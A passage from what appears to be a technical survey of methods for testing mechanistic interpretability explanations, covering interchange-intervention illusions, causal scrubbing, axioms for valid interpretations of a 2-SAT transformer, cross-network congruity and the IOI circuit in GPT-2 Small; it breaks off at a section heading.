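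Suppose we patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves h3 untouched. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same output that patching h3 gives. The patch works because the variation in h1 switches on h2. Although the inserted value along this direction comes from a real input, combining it with the rest of the base activations produces a state that no input could produce.

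Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the IOI task. Earlier work on the IOI circuit had found that the model passes along a signal about which name came first, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. They used DAS to find a direction for this signal in that MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They measured the percentage by which patching reduced the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names. A reduction of more than 100% means the wrong name now scores higher on average, and a negative value means the patch widened the gap in favor of the right name.

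| Location | Learned direction | Same direction, without the part that later steps ignore | All activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues got similar results from patching the direction, its relevant part or everything. In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. The MLP has many such parts because it has 3,072 activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream. The researchers thought it unlikely that the MLP holds two signals that normally cancel out, partly because they could find an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

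They expect similar directions in most MLPs that sit between two communicating components. They made a larger model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by patching one direction in an MLP, and showed that such patches are closely related to a popular method for editing facts in a model's weights. Successfully editing a fact in a layer therefore doesn't show that the layer stores it.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects to the word "illusion" and argues that the test in the table's middle column would reject good explanations too. In the three-activation network, removing the part of h3's direction, (0, 0, 1), that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along this remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test appears to reject the one activation that everyone agrees is right.

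That result depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do in their experiments, the patch gives 5, but so does patching the supposedly illusory direction with the same rescaling. Both directions fail the test at reduced length and pass it at full length, so the test cannot distinguish them in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the activations swaps the two directions. Their argument relies on GPT-2, where a comparable rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream.

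Wu and colleagues are more convincing about GPT-2, where the direction in the MLP had an IIA of only 4.2% although the model solves 91.6% of the examples. They interpret this as a failure to find any structure. They point out that the score gap can halve without changing any answer, for instance if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues prefer the gap because several components often share a signal, so a component that closes half of the gap may matter even if it never changes the answer alone.

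The two teams agree on most of the findings. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and found an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, and neither team concludes that the MLP normally supplies the signal. Researchers could have seen the problem from the low IIA in this case, but IIA would not have revealed it in the experiment on facts, where the patches often produced the intended answer. Wu and colleagues object that Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction in that experiment on the same pair of facts, so each direction may match only the trivial algorithm "return the source's answer".

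### Maps that do the algorithm's work

The usual form of DAS allows only rotations and similar linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map. Geiger and colleagues defend the broader definition in their 2025 paper because they do not want to assume that networks represent everything as directions. They cite small recurrent networks whose "onion" representations a linear map could not separate. They regard each choice of map as a hypothesis that experiments can refute.

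Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with unrestricted maps the experiments may be unable to refute anything. Their theorem says that any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network, under swaps between real inputs, if five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
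- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem depends largely on the assumption that different inputs produce different activations. If the activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can calculate from them whatever the algorithm would calculate. If every output is also reachable, the map can convert the result into activations that make the network give the predicted answer. The theorem does not apply to the network that adds y and z first, because that network gives (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) the same activations. Language models seldom map different inputs to the same activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely keep all inputs distinct, if rounding is ignored.

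The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, so they also tried to learn one. On the matching-pairs task, linear maps scored much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, which might suggest where the network holds its variables. Non-linear maps scored nearly perfectly at every layer, and above 80% even on a network with random weights. However, IIA stayed at about 50% for an algorithm that copies the first input before computing the answer, probably because the learned maps were too small.

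On the IOI task, non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on untrained Pythia models of every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These models cannot do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the model can. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map scored almost perfectly from the start of training. The linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance. An untrained model has learned no algorithm, so its 100% IIA is evidence only about the map.

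### Inputs that always agree

An algorithm can pass the test without matching how the network computes its output, even when the map is very simple. Suppose a network receives two bits, x1 and x2, copies x1 into an activation m, and outputs m. The proposed algorithm instead copies x2 into a variable M and outputs M, and the map pairs m with M. The test uses only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1). Replacing m in a run on (1, 1) with its value from (0, 0) changes the network's output to 0, and the same swap on M changes the algorithm's output to 0. Every other swap also gives matching outputs, so the algorithm passes even though it copies the wrong input. On (1, 0), the network outputs 1 but the algorithm outputs 0.

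The claim about mechanism is false even when restricted to inputs where x1 = x2, because the network reads x1 on those inputs too. Explanations that hold only for typical inputs can be useful, and this restriction makes all of the algorithm's predictions correct. But it also excludes the inputs that would reveal the error about mechanism, which are those made by changing x2 alone.

### Limiting the map and testing on new data

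Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when researchers have reason to think the network represents the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be, and suggest reporting the trade-off between the map's complexity and its accuracy. Researchers studying probes faced the same problem. They tried measuring how much a probe could memorise, or penalising its complexity, but neither approach settled how complex a probe should be.

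Requiring the map to be linear is useful but not sufficient. It would exclude the onion representations, but it would still let DAS find x + y in the network that only copies its inputs. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even linear maps can learn part of the task. An easy check is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If that map scores just as high, the original score is not evidence of anything the network learned.

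Both sides of the dispute over illusions support testing on new data. Makelov and colleagues evaluated their IOI directions on new names, objects and sentence templates, and Wu and colleagues insist on many training examples and a separate test set. The choice of test set also matters. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps did well on new sentences but failed when the training and test sentences had no names in common. A random split of the sentences would not have revealed that the maps' success depended on the particular names.

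However, Makelov and colleagues still found the effect in GPT-2's MLP on a separate test set. They recommend searching for a direction in the residual stream, which carries all information passed between layers at a given word, and then checking which components write to that direction and which read from it. A larger test set also would not help in the two-bit example if x1 and x2 were equal in every input. Researchers have to think of the rival explanation, that the network reads x1, and include an input for which the two explanations make different predictions.

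## Causal scrubbing: testing a hypothesis by swapping activations

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the network's performance unchanged if the hypothesis is right, whereas interchange interventions test whether swaps change the output as an algorithm predicts. *Causal Scrubbing*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in December 2022, introduced the method. At the time, most researchers designed new ablations to check each explanation. Redwood wanted a procedure that would derive the tests mechanically from the hypothesis and score the whole explanation with one number.

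### What a hypothesis consists of

A hypothesis in causal scrubbing has three parts:

- G is a computation graph of the network. Researchers may redraw it, for instance by splitting a head's output into two parts that add up to it, as long as it gives the same output on every input in the dataset.
- I is a simpler graph, the interpretation, whose nodes compute features that people can understand.
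- c is a correspondence that gives each node of I its own node in G. If one node feeds another in I, the matching nodes must also be connected in G.

Under the hypothesis, any node of G without a counterpart in I is unimportant for the behaviour. Causal scrubbing uses I only to decide which inputs are interchangeable, so the correspondence, unlike an alignment map, does not translate activations into values.

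In Redwood's small example, the input is three numbers, and the task is to determine whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. Nodes A, B and C each receive all three numbers and feed into D. The hypothesis is that A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second, D computes whether either result is true, and C does not matter.

### The algorithm, step by step

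The procedure starts at the output and works backwards:

1. Pick a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), and keep only its correct answer, "true".
2. Pick any input for which D should also be "true", such as (8, 0, 4).
3. For A, pick an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number is greater than 3, such as (4, 1, 9). For B, pick one that agrees with it on the second number, such as (2, 3, 6). For C, pick any input at random.
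4. A should depend only on the first number, so keep the 4 and take the other two numbers from a random input, which might give (4, 6, 0). Do the same for B, keeping the 3, which might give (9, 3, 5).
5. Run A, B and C on their separate inputs, pass the results to D, and score its output against the reference answer.

If the hypothesis is right, A gives "true", B gives "false" and D gives "true", even though the network never ran on (5, 6, 7). If A also depended on the third number, some of these replacements would change the answer. Researchers repeat the procedure many times and average the scores.

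Causal scrubbing can give every path from input to output its own input, so it can mix more inputs in one run than ordinary interchange interventions. It can also be slow, because the number of paths may grow exponentially with the size of I.

Replacing C's activation with one from a random input is an example of resampling ablation. Redwood prefers it to inserting zero or an average because the claim being tested is usually that a component carries no relevant information. Even when that claim is true, the network can need the component's values to stay in their usual range. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer draft from the same team (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues), describes a network that normally relies on module M2 but falls back on M3 when M2 is switched off. Zeroing M2 triggers the fallback, so M2 looks irrelevant. If M2's activation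 comes from another input instead, the network uses the wrong information and performance drops.

The score is the share of loss recovered, where loss is the average prediction error:

loss recovered = (L_base − L_scrubbed) / (L_base − L_model)

L_model is the network's ordinary loss and L_scrubbed is its loss after scrubbing. L_base is the loss when researchers shuffle the correct answers, so that they no longer match the network's outputs. A score of 100% means scrubbing left the average loss unchanged. The score can be negative or exceed 100%, so it is not a true fraction.

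### Balanced parentheses

Chan and colleagues first tried the method on a three-layer transformer, with two attention heads per layer, that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The model classifies 99.99% of random strings correctly, with a loss of 0.0003. Shuffling the answers raises the loss to 4.30.

A string is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and, reading from the right, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones. The team's earlier work suggested that two heads check the totals and a third checks the running count.

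| Hypothesis | Loss after scrubbing | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads compare the totals, a third checks the running count | 0.52 | 88% |
| The two heads also check that the string starts with "(" | 0.30 | 93% |
| As above, plus how the two heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% |
| As in the second row, plus a separate running-count check at each position | 0.97 | 77% |
| The same, with a more accurate version of the running count | 0.68 | 84% |
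| The details from the third and fifth rows together | 1.22 | 72% |

The first hypothesis treated ")(()" as equivalent to a balanced string for the two heads that compare totals. But those heads also respond when a string starts with a closing parenthesis, so the swaps inserted evidence of imbalance into runs on balanced strings. Correcting this cut the loss on balanced strings from 1.31 to 0.65. Chan and colleagues note that the 88% alone would not have revealed the mistake, because a string with equal totals usually passes both versions of the test.

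Later hypotheses specified more of the computation, which allowed more swaps. Testing the running count at each position required up to 40 separate inputs, and a stray sign of imbalance in any one of them could flip the answer. The more accurate version accounted for an early head that pays some attention to parentheses it was assumed to ignore.

The final 72% overstates how good the result is. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so a program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of about 0.57, less than half of the scrubbed network's 1.22. The scrubbed network does classify 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced", but its loss is high because it remains very confident when it is wrong. The baseline loss of 4.30 is high for the same reason, which inflates the share recovered.

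### Induction in a small language model

Induction means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If a passage mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs", a model can use the earlier name to predict "ley". In *Causal Scrubbing: Results on Induction Heads*, the Redwood team studied a language model with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. Two heads in the second layer performed induction. On text where induction tends to help, replacing these heads' outputs with their outputs from another text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the team used the higher loss as the baseline.

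An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token to determine where to attend, then copies a value from there. In the standard account of induction, the query and the value each depend only on the token at their own position. The key depends only on the preceding token, which a first-layer head passes along. The key at "ley" therefore encodes the "urs" before it, so it matches the query from the second "urs".

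The team scrubbed the three inputs separately and then all together:

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Add the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leave four first-layer heads unscrubbed for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
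| Instead, for queries, treat three of those heads as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The standard account recovered 35% of a loss gap of 0.053, which left the loss at about 0.194. The error from each part except the query seemed tolerable alone, but the errors accumulated. When the team asked some of the researchers behind the original work on induction heads to guess the score, they were roughly right.

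The 91% hypothesis scored highest partly because it left four heads unswapped and did not specify what they contribute. The 86% hypothesis is more informative because it specifies what three of those heads do, so it exposes more of the network to swaps. A further refinement repaired the standard account and raised the score to 89%, but made the account much more complicated. It added special rules for quotation marks, "a", "an", full stops and "to", where the first-layer head often attends to a token other than the previous one.

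These scores have no agreed threshold for success. A few months after publication, Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, wrote in the comments on *Causal Scrubbing*, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He thought a score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but he could not tell whether lower scores meant that it missed minor details or was nearly useless. The scores are more informative for comparing similarly specific hypotheses about the same network.

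### How a false hypothesis can pass

A vague hypothesis can get a perfect score. One baseline in the parentheses experiment treats the whole network as a single node that computes whether the string is balanced. Scrubbing can then swap outputs only between strings with the same correct answer, so it recovers 100% of the loss without testing anything about the network's interior. Similarly, a commenter replying to a critique of the method pointed out that scrubbing can distinguish between sorting algorithms, which have identical outputs, only if the hypothesis includes their intermediate steps rather than a single node labelled "sort".

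Errors can also cancel. Suppose an induction head adds 10 to the score of the right word, an inhibitory head subtracts 3, and other components add 3. A hypothesis that includes only the induction head predicts the correct total of 10, even though it omits the other components. Errors can cancel across inputs too, because the method compares average losses. If scrubbing raises the loss from 0.1 to 0.5 on one input and lowers it from 0.5 to 0.1 on another, the average stays at 0.3. Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested the method on artificial graphs whose workings they knew. It identified true hypotheses and could measure how wrong some false ones were, but it accepted others because their errors cancelled.

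A similar thing happened in the parentheses experiment. When Chan and colleagues split the information reaching the third head at each position into several pieces and drew the pieces from different strings, the share recovered rose from 77% to 84%. This more specific hypothesis allowed extra swaps, which should have made the test harder, but mixing pieces from several strings diluted the stray signs of imbalance that any one string might carry. They concluded that the improvement was not legitimate.

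A false hypothesis can even supply information that the network lacks. Chan and colleagues imagine a network that cannot compute the answer to a yes-or-no question, but can guess or output "I don't know". A right guess scores 2 on easy inputs and 10 on hard ones, while a wrong guess scores −1 on easy inputs and −20 on hard ones. "I don't know" always scores 0, so the network guesses on easy inputs and outputs "I don't know" on hard ones. Its average score is 0.25 if easy and hard inputs are equally common.

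Now suppose a hypothesis claims that the network computes the correct answer on hard inputs. To scrub a hard input whose answer is "yes", the procedure picks any input on which the network would supposedly output "yes". Half of the candidates are easy inputs on which it happened to output "yes". The scrubbed network therefore answers half of the hard inputs correctly and gets none wrong, and its average score rises to about 2.6. An increase like this could hide a real omission elsewhere in a larger hypothesis.

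The dataset also limits what causal scrubbing can test. Like interchange interventions, scrubbing cannot separate features that always occur together in the dataset, and if no other input shares a required property, there is nothing to swap. Continuous features cause a related problem, because the method only allows swaps between inputs whose values match exactly, even when other inputs have nearly equal values.

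Chan and colleagues propose adding an adversary, who may make the hypothesis more specific by forbidding some of its swaps. If the score then changes a lot, the original hypothesis left out something important. In the parentheses experiment, an adversary could require all the pieces to come from the same string, which would return the score to 77%. The team had not solved the case where the adversary redraws the network's graph in a way incompatible with the original hypothesis. More than one hypothesis might also survive every challenge.

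### Disagreements about what counts as an explanation

Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions usually judge a hypothesis by the network's final output. A third method, locally consistent abstraction, checks one step at a time and requires an explicit translation τ from activations to the algorithm's variables. For each variable X it tests whether

f_X(τ(p)) = τ(g_X(p))

where p is the set of activations feeding the matching part of the network, g_X is the network's next step, and f_X is the algorithm's. In words, translating and then computing must give the same result as computing and then translating.

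Suppose a network computes a + b twice, in activations k1 and k2, and outputs their average. The hypothesis is that the network outputs the value of k1, and it does not include k2. On the input (3, 1), k1, k2 and the output are all 4, so every local step matches. The two copies are equal on every ordinary run, so the hypothesis passes the local test.

Causal scrubbing rejects the hypothesis. Since k2 is unimportant under the hypothesis, scrubbing may replace it with its value on the input (5, 2), which is 7. The output then becomes (4 + 7)/2 = 5.5 instead of 4. An interchange intervention also rejects the hypothesis, because when k1 is taken from (5, 2), the algorithm predicts 7 but the network again outputs 5.5.

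Conversely, causal scrubbing can accept a false hypothesis that the other methods reject. Suppose a network stores a in h1 and b in h2 and then adds them. A false hypothesis says that each activation holds both numbers and that the last step reads b from h1 and a from h2. Scrubbing may replace h1 only with its value on an input that has the same a and b, which changes nothing, so the hypothesis passes. But if we insert h1 from (5, 2) into a run on (3, 1), the algorithm predicts 3 + 2 = 5 and the network outputs 5 + 1 = 6. The hypothesis also fails the local test, because no translation can recover b from h1, which holds only a.

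"Explanation" can mean an account that includes everything the output depends on, or one that includes only what the network computes. The hypothesis about k1 meets only the second standard. Someone who plans to edit the network needs to know about both copies, but one may be enough for someone who wants to know how the network computes the sum on ordinary inputs. The hypothesis about h1 and h2 is harder to defend because it passes only because it rules out every informative swap. Full causal abstraction, which compares intermediate values as well as outputs under intervention, would reject both hypotheses.

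### Use since 2022

Few researchers adopted the full algorithm. Reviewing the post about a year later, Shlegeris wrote that the algorithm was somewhat annoying to implement and made explanations look bad, and that the field put little effort into checking faithfulness. The method's negative results had helped persuade Redwood to abandon interpretability within months. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a network larger than a toy, and no longer considered measures of faithfulness very important. The two experiments give limited support to so broad a conclusion, because both networks were tiny and refinement raised the induction score from 35% to 89%. They do give reason to distrust simple explanations of larger networks when those explanations have not been tested in a comparable way.

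Another researcher replied that the method had worked fairly well on small networks. Explanations of networks that do modular arithmetic (addition that wraps round, as on a clock) had held up when tested with it, and two researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a pair of interpretability puzzles. One of the researchers behind ACDC, an automated method that looks for the parts of a network involved in a behaviour, said in the same comments that causal scrubbing had inspired it. Causal scrubbing needs someone to propose an explanation first, but ACDC can start searching with only a dataset and a measure of behaviour.

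## Axioms for a valid interpretation: a network that solves logic problems

Tests based on the final output, such as causal scrubbing, can pass a wrong account of the intermediate steps. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) propose four conditions that also cover these steps. They call them axioms, in the same sense as the axioms that define a group in mathematics. An algorithm is a valid interpretation of a network if it satisfies all four to within a stated error rate.

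The idea comes from abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing computer programs that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. It replaces exact values with coarser ones and runs the program on those. If we keep only the signs of numbers, −3 × 7 becomes "negative times positive", which is negative. But −3 + 7 becomes "negative plus positive", which could have any sign, so the signs alone don't always determine the answer.

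In program analysis, the coarse answer must be correct for every input it covers, but Palumbo and colleagues require only that the algorithm and the network agree with high probability on inputs drawn from a stated distribution.

### The four axioms

The axioms apply to a network split into parts that run one after another and an algorithm split into the same number of steps. For each part i, an abstraction function α_i turns the activations after that part into the algorithm's values, much as a probe does. A concretisation function γ_i turns the algorithm's values back into activations that the rest of the network can use.

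Let T_i(x) be the activations after the first i parts of the network have run on input x, R_i the remaining parts, and T(x) the final output. Let h_i be step i of the algorithm and H_i its first i steps together. Each axiom is an equation that must hold with probability at least 1 − ε for every i.

Two of the axioms are about matching what the network computes. Prefix equivalence compares everything up to a given layer. Running the first i steps of the algorithm must give the same values as running the first i parts of the network and translating the result:

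α_i(T_i(x)) = H_i(α_0(x))

Component equivalence is the same check as in locally consistent abstraction, which gives step i the network's own earlier activations in translated form:

α_i(T_i(x)) = h_i(α_{i−1}(T_{i−1}(x)))

The other two are about replacing parts of the network with the proposed steps. Prefix replaceability requires that the final output stay the same when the first i steps of the algorithm replace the first i parts of the network:

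T(x) = R_i(γ_i(H_i(α_0(x))))

Component replaceability requires the same when step i replaces only part i:

T(x) = R_i(γ_i(h_i(α_{i−1}(T_{i−1}(x)))))

Researchers can estimate ε by counting the test inputs on which an equation fails. Palumbo and colleagues report the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, so even a perfect match on their 80,000 test formulas gives an ε of 0.0000374 rather than 0.

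### How the network decides whether a formula can be true

The main case study is a small transformer trained on 2-SAT, a standard logic problem that involves deciding whether a formula such as "(x0 or x1) and (x1 or not x2)" is satisfiable. Each bracketed part is a clause, and each entry in a clause, such as "not x2", is a literal. The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Here, setting x0 to true and the others to false works.

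Palumbo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on 1.2 million random formulas, each with ten clauses and up to five variables. It classified 99.76% of test formulas correctly. They then worked out its algorithm in stages.

The analysis began with the attention patterns. In the first layer, the second literal of each clause attended mainly to itself and to the literal before it. In the second layer, attention concentrated on those same positions. This suggested that the first layer parses the formula, collecting each clause in one place. A calculation from the weights supported this by showing that, whatever the formula, most of the second literal's attention stays within its own clause. The only exception is the first clause, where the spare attention goes to an opening bracket that carries no useful information.

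Attention patterns did not explain the second layer, so the researchers traced what raised the score for "satisfiable". The attention heads' direct contribution lowered the score on every formula the researchers examined, so a prediction of "satisfiable" had to come from the MLP. Only 34 of the MLP's 512 neurons had a noticeable effect, and all of them raised the score. Each responded most strongly to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. The formulas have five variables and therefore only 32 possible assignments, and the network seemed to check them all.

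The researchers described the neurons in two ways. In the simple version, each neuron fires if any assignment on its list satisfies the formula. Neuron 36, for example, has one assignment on its list, with only x0 and x1 true. The detailed version uses small decision trees, which the researchers fitted automatically, to allow exceptions. In this version, neuron 36 fires if the same assignment satisfies the formula, unless the assignment with only x1 and x3 true also satisfies it.

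The full algorithm parses the clauses, evaluates the assignments, and answers "satisfiable" if any of the 34 neurons fires. The table gives its error rates with the decision trees. Where the simple version has a different error rate, the table shows it in brackets.

| Axiom | Parse clauses | Evaluate assignments | Combine with "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% (30.9%) | 1.28% (0.29%) |
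| Component equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% (30.9%) | 0.43% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.18% | 1.28% (0.29%) | 1.28% (0.29%) |
| Component replaceability | 4.18% | 1.28% (0.29%) | 0.43% |

The 18.2% error rate is less bad than it looks, because a formula counts as an error if the algorithm gets any of the 34 neurons wrong. If the neurons' errors were independent, an error rate of about 0.6% per neuron would produce it. The 4.18% figure comes from the translation back into activations, which inserts one standard representation for each clause and average activations everywhere else.

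### Why matching outputs was not enough

The simple version reproduces the network's final answers better than the decision trees do, with an error of 0.29% instead of 1.28%, but it is much worse at predicting which neurons fire. Someone who checked only outputs would therefore have chosen the version that describes the network's neurons less accurately.

Palumbo and colleagues' published lists of assignments explain this result. In the simple version, the neurons' lists together cover all 32 assignments, so the algorithm is a perfect 2-SAT solver and disagrees with the network only when the network is wrong. The decision trees leave two assignments uncovered, so they reject any formula that no other assignment satisfies. The standard fast methods for 2-SAT would match the network's outputs as well as the simple version does, although they do not try assignments one by one.

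Testing each step separately would not have been enough either. Palumbo and colleagues deliberately damaged their algorithm's parser by giving each clause a 1% chance of being replaced with a random one, which caused parsing errors in about 9.5% of formulas. Component equivalence for the two later steps did not change, because that test gives each step the network's own activations. The prefix equivalence error did rise, from 18.2% to 21.2% after the second step and from 1.28% to 3.15% after the last.

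In the worst case, errors add up from step to step, so an interpretation with a 1% error at each of 100 steps has no guaranteed accuracy overall. Errors can also shrink, as in this network, where most mistakes about individual neurons do not affect the answer because one firing neuron is enough for the network to answer "satisfiable".

### What the axioms add, and what they leave open

The separate error rates show that the parser is almost exactly right, that the account of the neurons is the weakest part, and that its mistakes rarely affect the answer. A single score would not show most of this. The axioms also require an interpretation to be complete enough to run. Palumbo and colleagues sketch how to apply them to the IOI circuit but do not carry out the test, because the published account does not specify what information some heads pass on or how the model combines heads that do the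 same job.

The axioms set no upper limit on ε. All four must hold with the same ε, so the worst entry, an ε of 18.2%, limits the accuracy of the 2-SAT interpretation.

The error rates also depend on which values count as equal. The parser's score is near-perfect when "x0 or x1" and "x1 or x0" count as the same clause, but its error rises to 84.9% if the order has to match. Ignoring the order is reasonable here, since the order makes no logical difference and hardly affects the second layer.

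The choice is harder to defend in the second case study, an earlier network that adds two numbers modulo 113. Its middle step produces continuous values, and when Palumbo and colleagues rounded them to one decimal place, the algorithm failed to match the network on nearly every input. It matched perfectly when they counted values as equal if swapping them had no effect on later steps. But that definition makes the check of the internal values depend on their effect on the output, when the check was supposed to be separate.

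Translations involve similar choices. In the 2-SAT network, a neuron counts as firing when its activation exceeds 0.5, but the translation back into activations sets a firing neuron to 2. Without this amplification, replacing the first two parts changes 24.9% of the answers instead of 1.28%. A flexible translation, like a flexible alignment map, can hide a mistake. If a network stores 1/x but the proposed algorithm stores x, α can invert the number, unless researchers restrict α to linear functions.

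Researchers also have to choose how to divide the network into parts. If they treat the whole network as one part, they can compare only the outputs, as with a single-node hypothesis in causal scrubbing. Replacing one part at a time can miss errors in redundant parts. Palumbo and colleagues outline a stronger axiom that involves replacing several parts at once, but nobody can yet check it efficiently.

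Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, doubt that layers are the right parts, because some circuits cross layers and the same computation can often fit into more or fewer of them. They would search for a better division of the network. They require an explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct each part to within a tolerance the user sets, and they prefer the shortest explanation that passes. The first requirement rules out descriptions such as "a mathematical function", and the preference for short explanations gives simplicity a formal role, which the four axioms do not. But they acknowledge that some readers will find an explanation harder to understand than others will. Palumbo and colleagues deliberately leave that question out, while Barez and colleagues list human interpretability as a separate dimension of evaluation,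 along with stability across random seeds and rephrased inputs.

### Comparing networks without stating the algorithm

The axioms can only test an algorithm that someone has already written down. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks share an interpretation, without specifying that interpretation. If a large network shared an interpretation with a small one, researchers could study the small network instead.

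They call a network an implementation of an interpretation if the interpretation is an abstraction of it, in the sense of causal abstraction, and approximates its outputs closely enough. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations, and approximately equivalent if

d_interp(A1, A2) = d_H(implementations of A1, implementations of A2) < ε

Here d_H is the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any implementation of either interpretation to the nearest implementation of the other. Researchers must fix the level of detail before calculating it. Otherwise they could describe any two networks with the same outputs as a single step from input to output, and the two would count as equivalent.

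Listing every implementation is impractical, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples, with a score they call congruity:

1. Make variants of each network by altering components that do not affect the behaviour. The variants should keep the original's interpretation.
2. Take two variants of network 1 and one of network 2. Check whether the first variant's activations are closer to its sibling's than to the outsider's. The distance depends on how well a linear function can turn one network's activations into the other's, in both directions.
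3. Do the same with two variants of network 2 and one of network 1.
4. Repeat many times. If p1 and p2 are the shares of trials in which the siblings were closer, congruity is 1 − |p1 + p2 − 1|.

If the networks share an interpretation, siblings should be closer only half the time, so p1 and p2 are both 0.5 and congruity is 1. If siblings are always closer, congruity is 0. However, the formula can miss a difference between the networks. If the variants of network 1 form a tight cluster in the middle of widely scattered variants of network 2, p1 can be close to 1 and p2 close to 0, which also gives a congruity of about 1.

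Sun and Toneva tested the score on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. They designed six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflected how closely the algorithms were related.

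On the IOI task, congruity averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits. But Sun and Toneva used those findings to decide which components to alter, so the experiment does not show how well the method works on a network that nobody has analysed. In general, the method needs only a list of unimportant components, which is easier to obtain than a full circuit.

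They also prove an upper bound on the distance between two interpretations:

d_interp ≤ κ1 + κ2 + d_repr + s + 2ω

Each κ is the greatest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation, and d_repr is the distance between the two networks' activations. The term s covers differences between the networks' outputs and the error in linearly predicting activations and outputs from each other. The last term, ω, is the error from using activations to measure distances between circuits. Similar activations therefore guarantee similar interpretations only if each interpretation's implementations are also similar to one another. The bound is at least 2κ even for two identical interpretations, whose true distance is 0.

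A matching lower bound is supposed to show when interpretations must differ:

d_interp ≥ (d_repr − s) / (L + 1)

L limits how much the activations can change when the circuit changes. But a lemma in the paper's appendix proves that d_repr is never greater than s under the same assumptions. The right-hand side of the bound is therefore never positive, so the bound cannot be used to show that any two interpretations differ. The evidence that congruity can distinguish interpretations comes from the experiments.

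## Statistical tests for circuits, and networks whose circuits are known

Sun and Toneva could compare GPT-2 with Pythia because earlier researchers had worked out which attention heads matter for the IOI task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) did this for GPT-2 Small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. To their knowledge, their work was then the largest attempt to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output. They also proposed three criteria for judging whether such an explanation is right.

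### The IOI circuit

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. On 100,000 sentences built from templates, it scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average gap of 3.56 between the two scores. Wang and colleagues looked for the heads responsible by working backwards from the output with path patching. Path patching inserts a head's activation from a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along chosen routes through the network. This separates the head's direct effect from its effect through other heads.

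Wang and colleagues found 26 heads in seven groups, which carry out the three steps that Tigges and colleagues later tracked in Pythia. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect the repeated name, and previous-token heads help the induction heads do this. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") do the steering, and name movers do the copying. Negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this may stop the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

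The researchers did not expect the seventh group. When they knocked out all the name movers at once, the score gap fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They called eight of these heads "backup name movers".

The circuit includes no MLPs. The model can still do the task if any one MLP other than the first is removed, but not if all the later ones are removed together. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs' role to future work.

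### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

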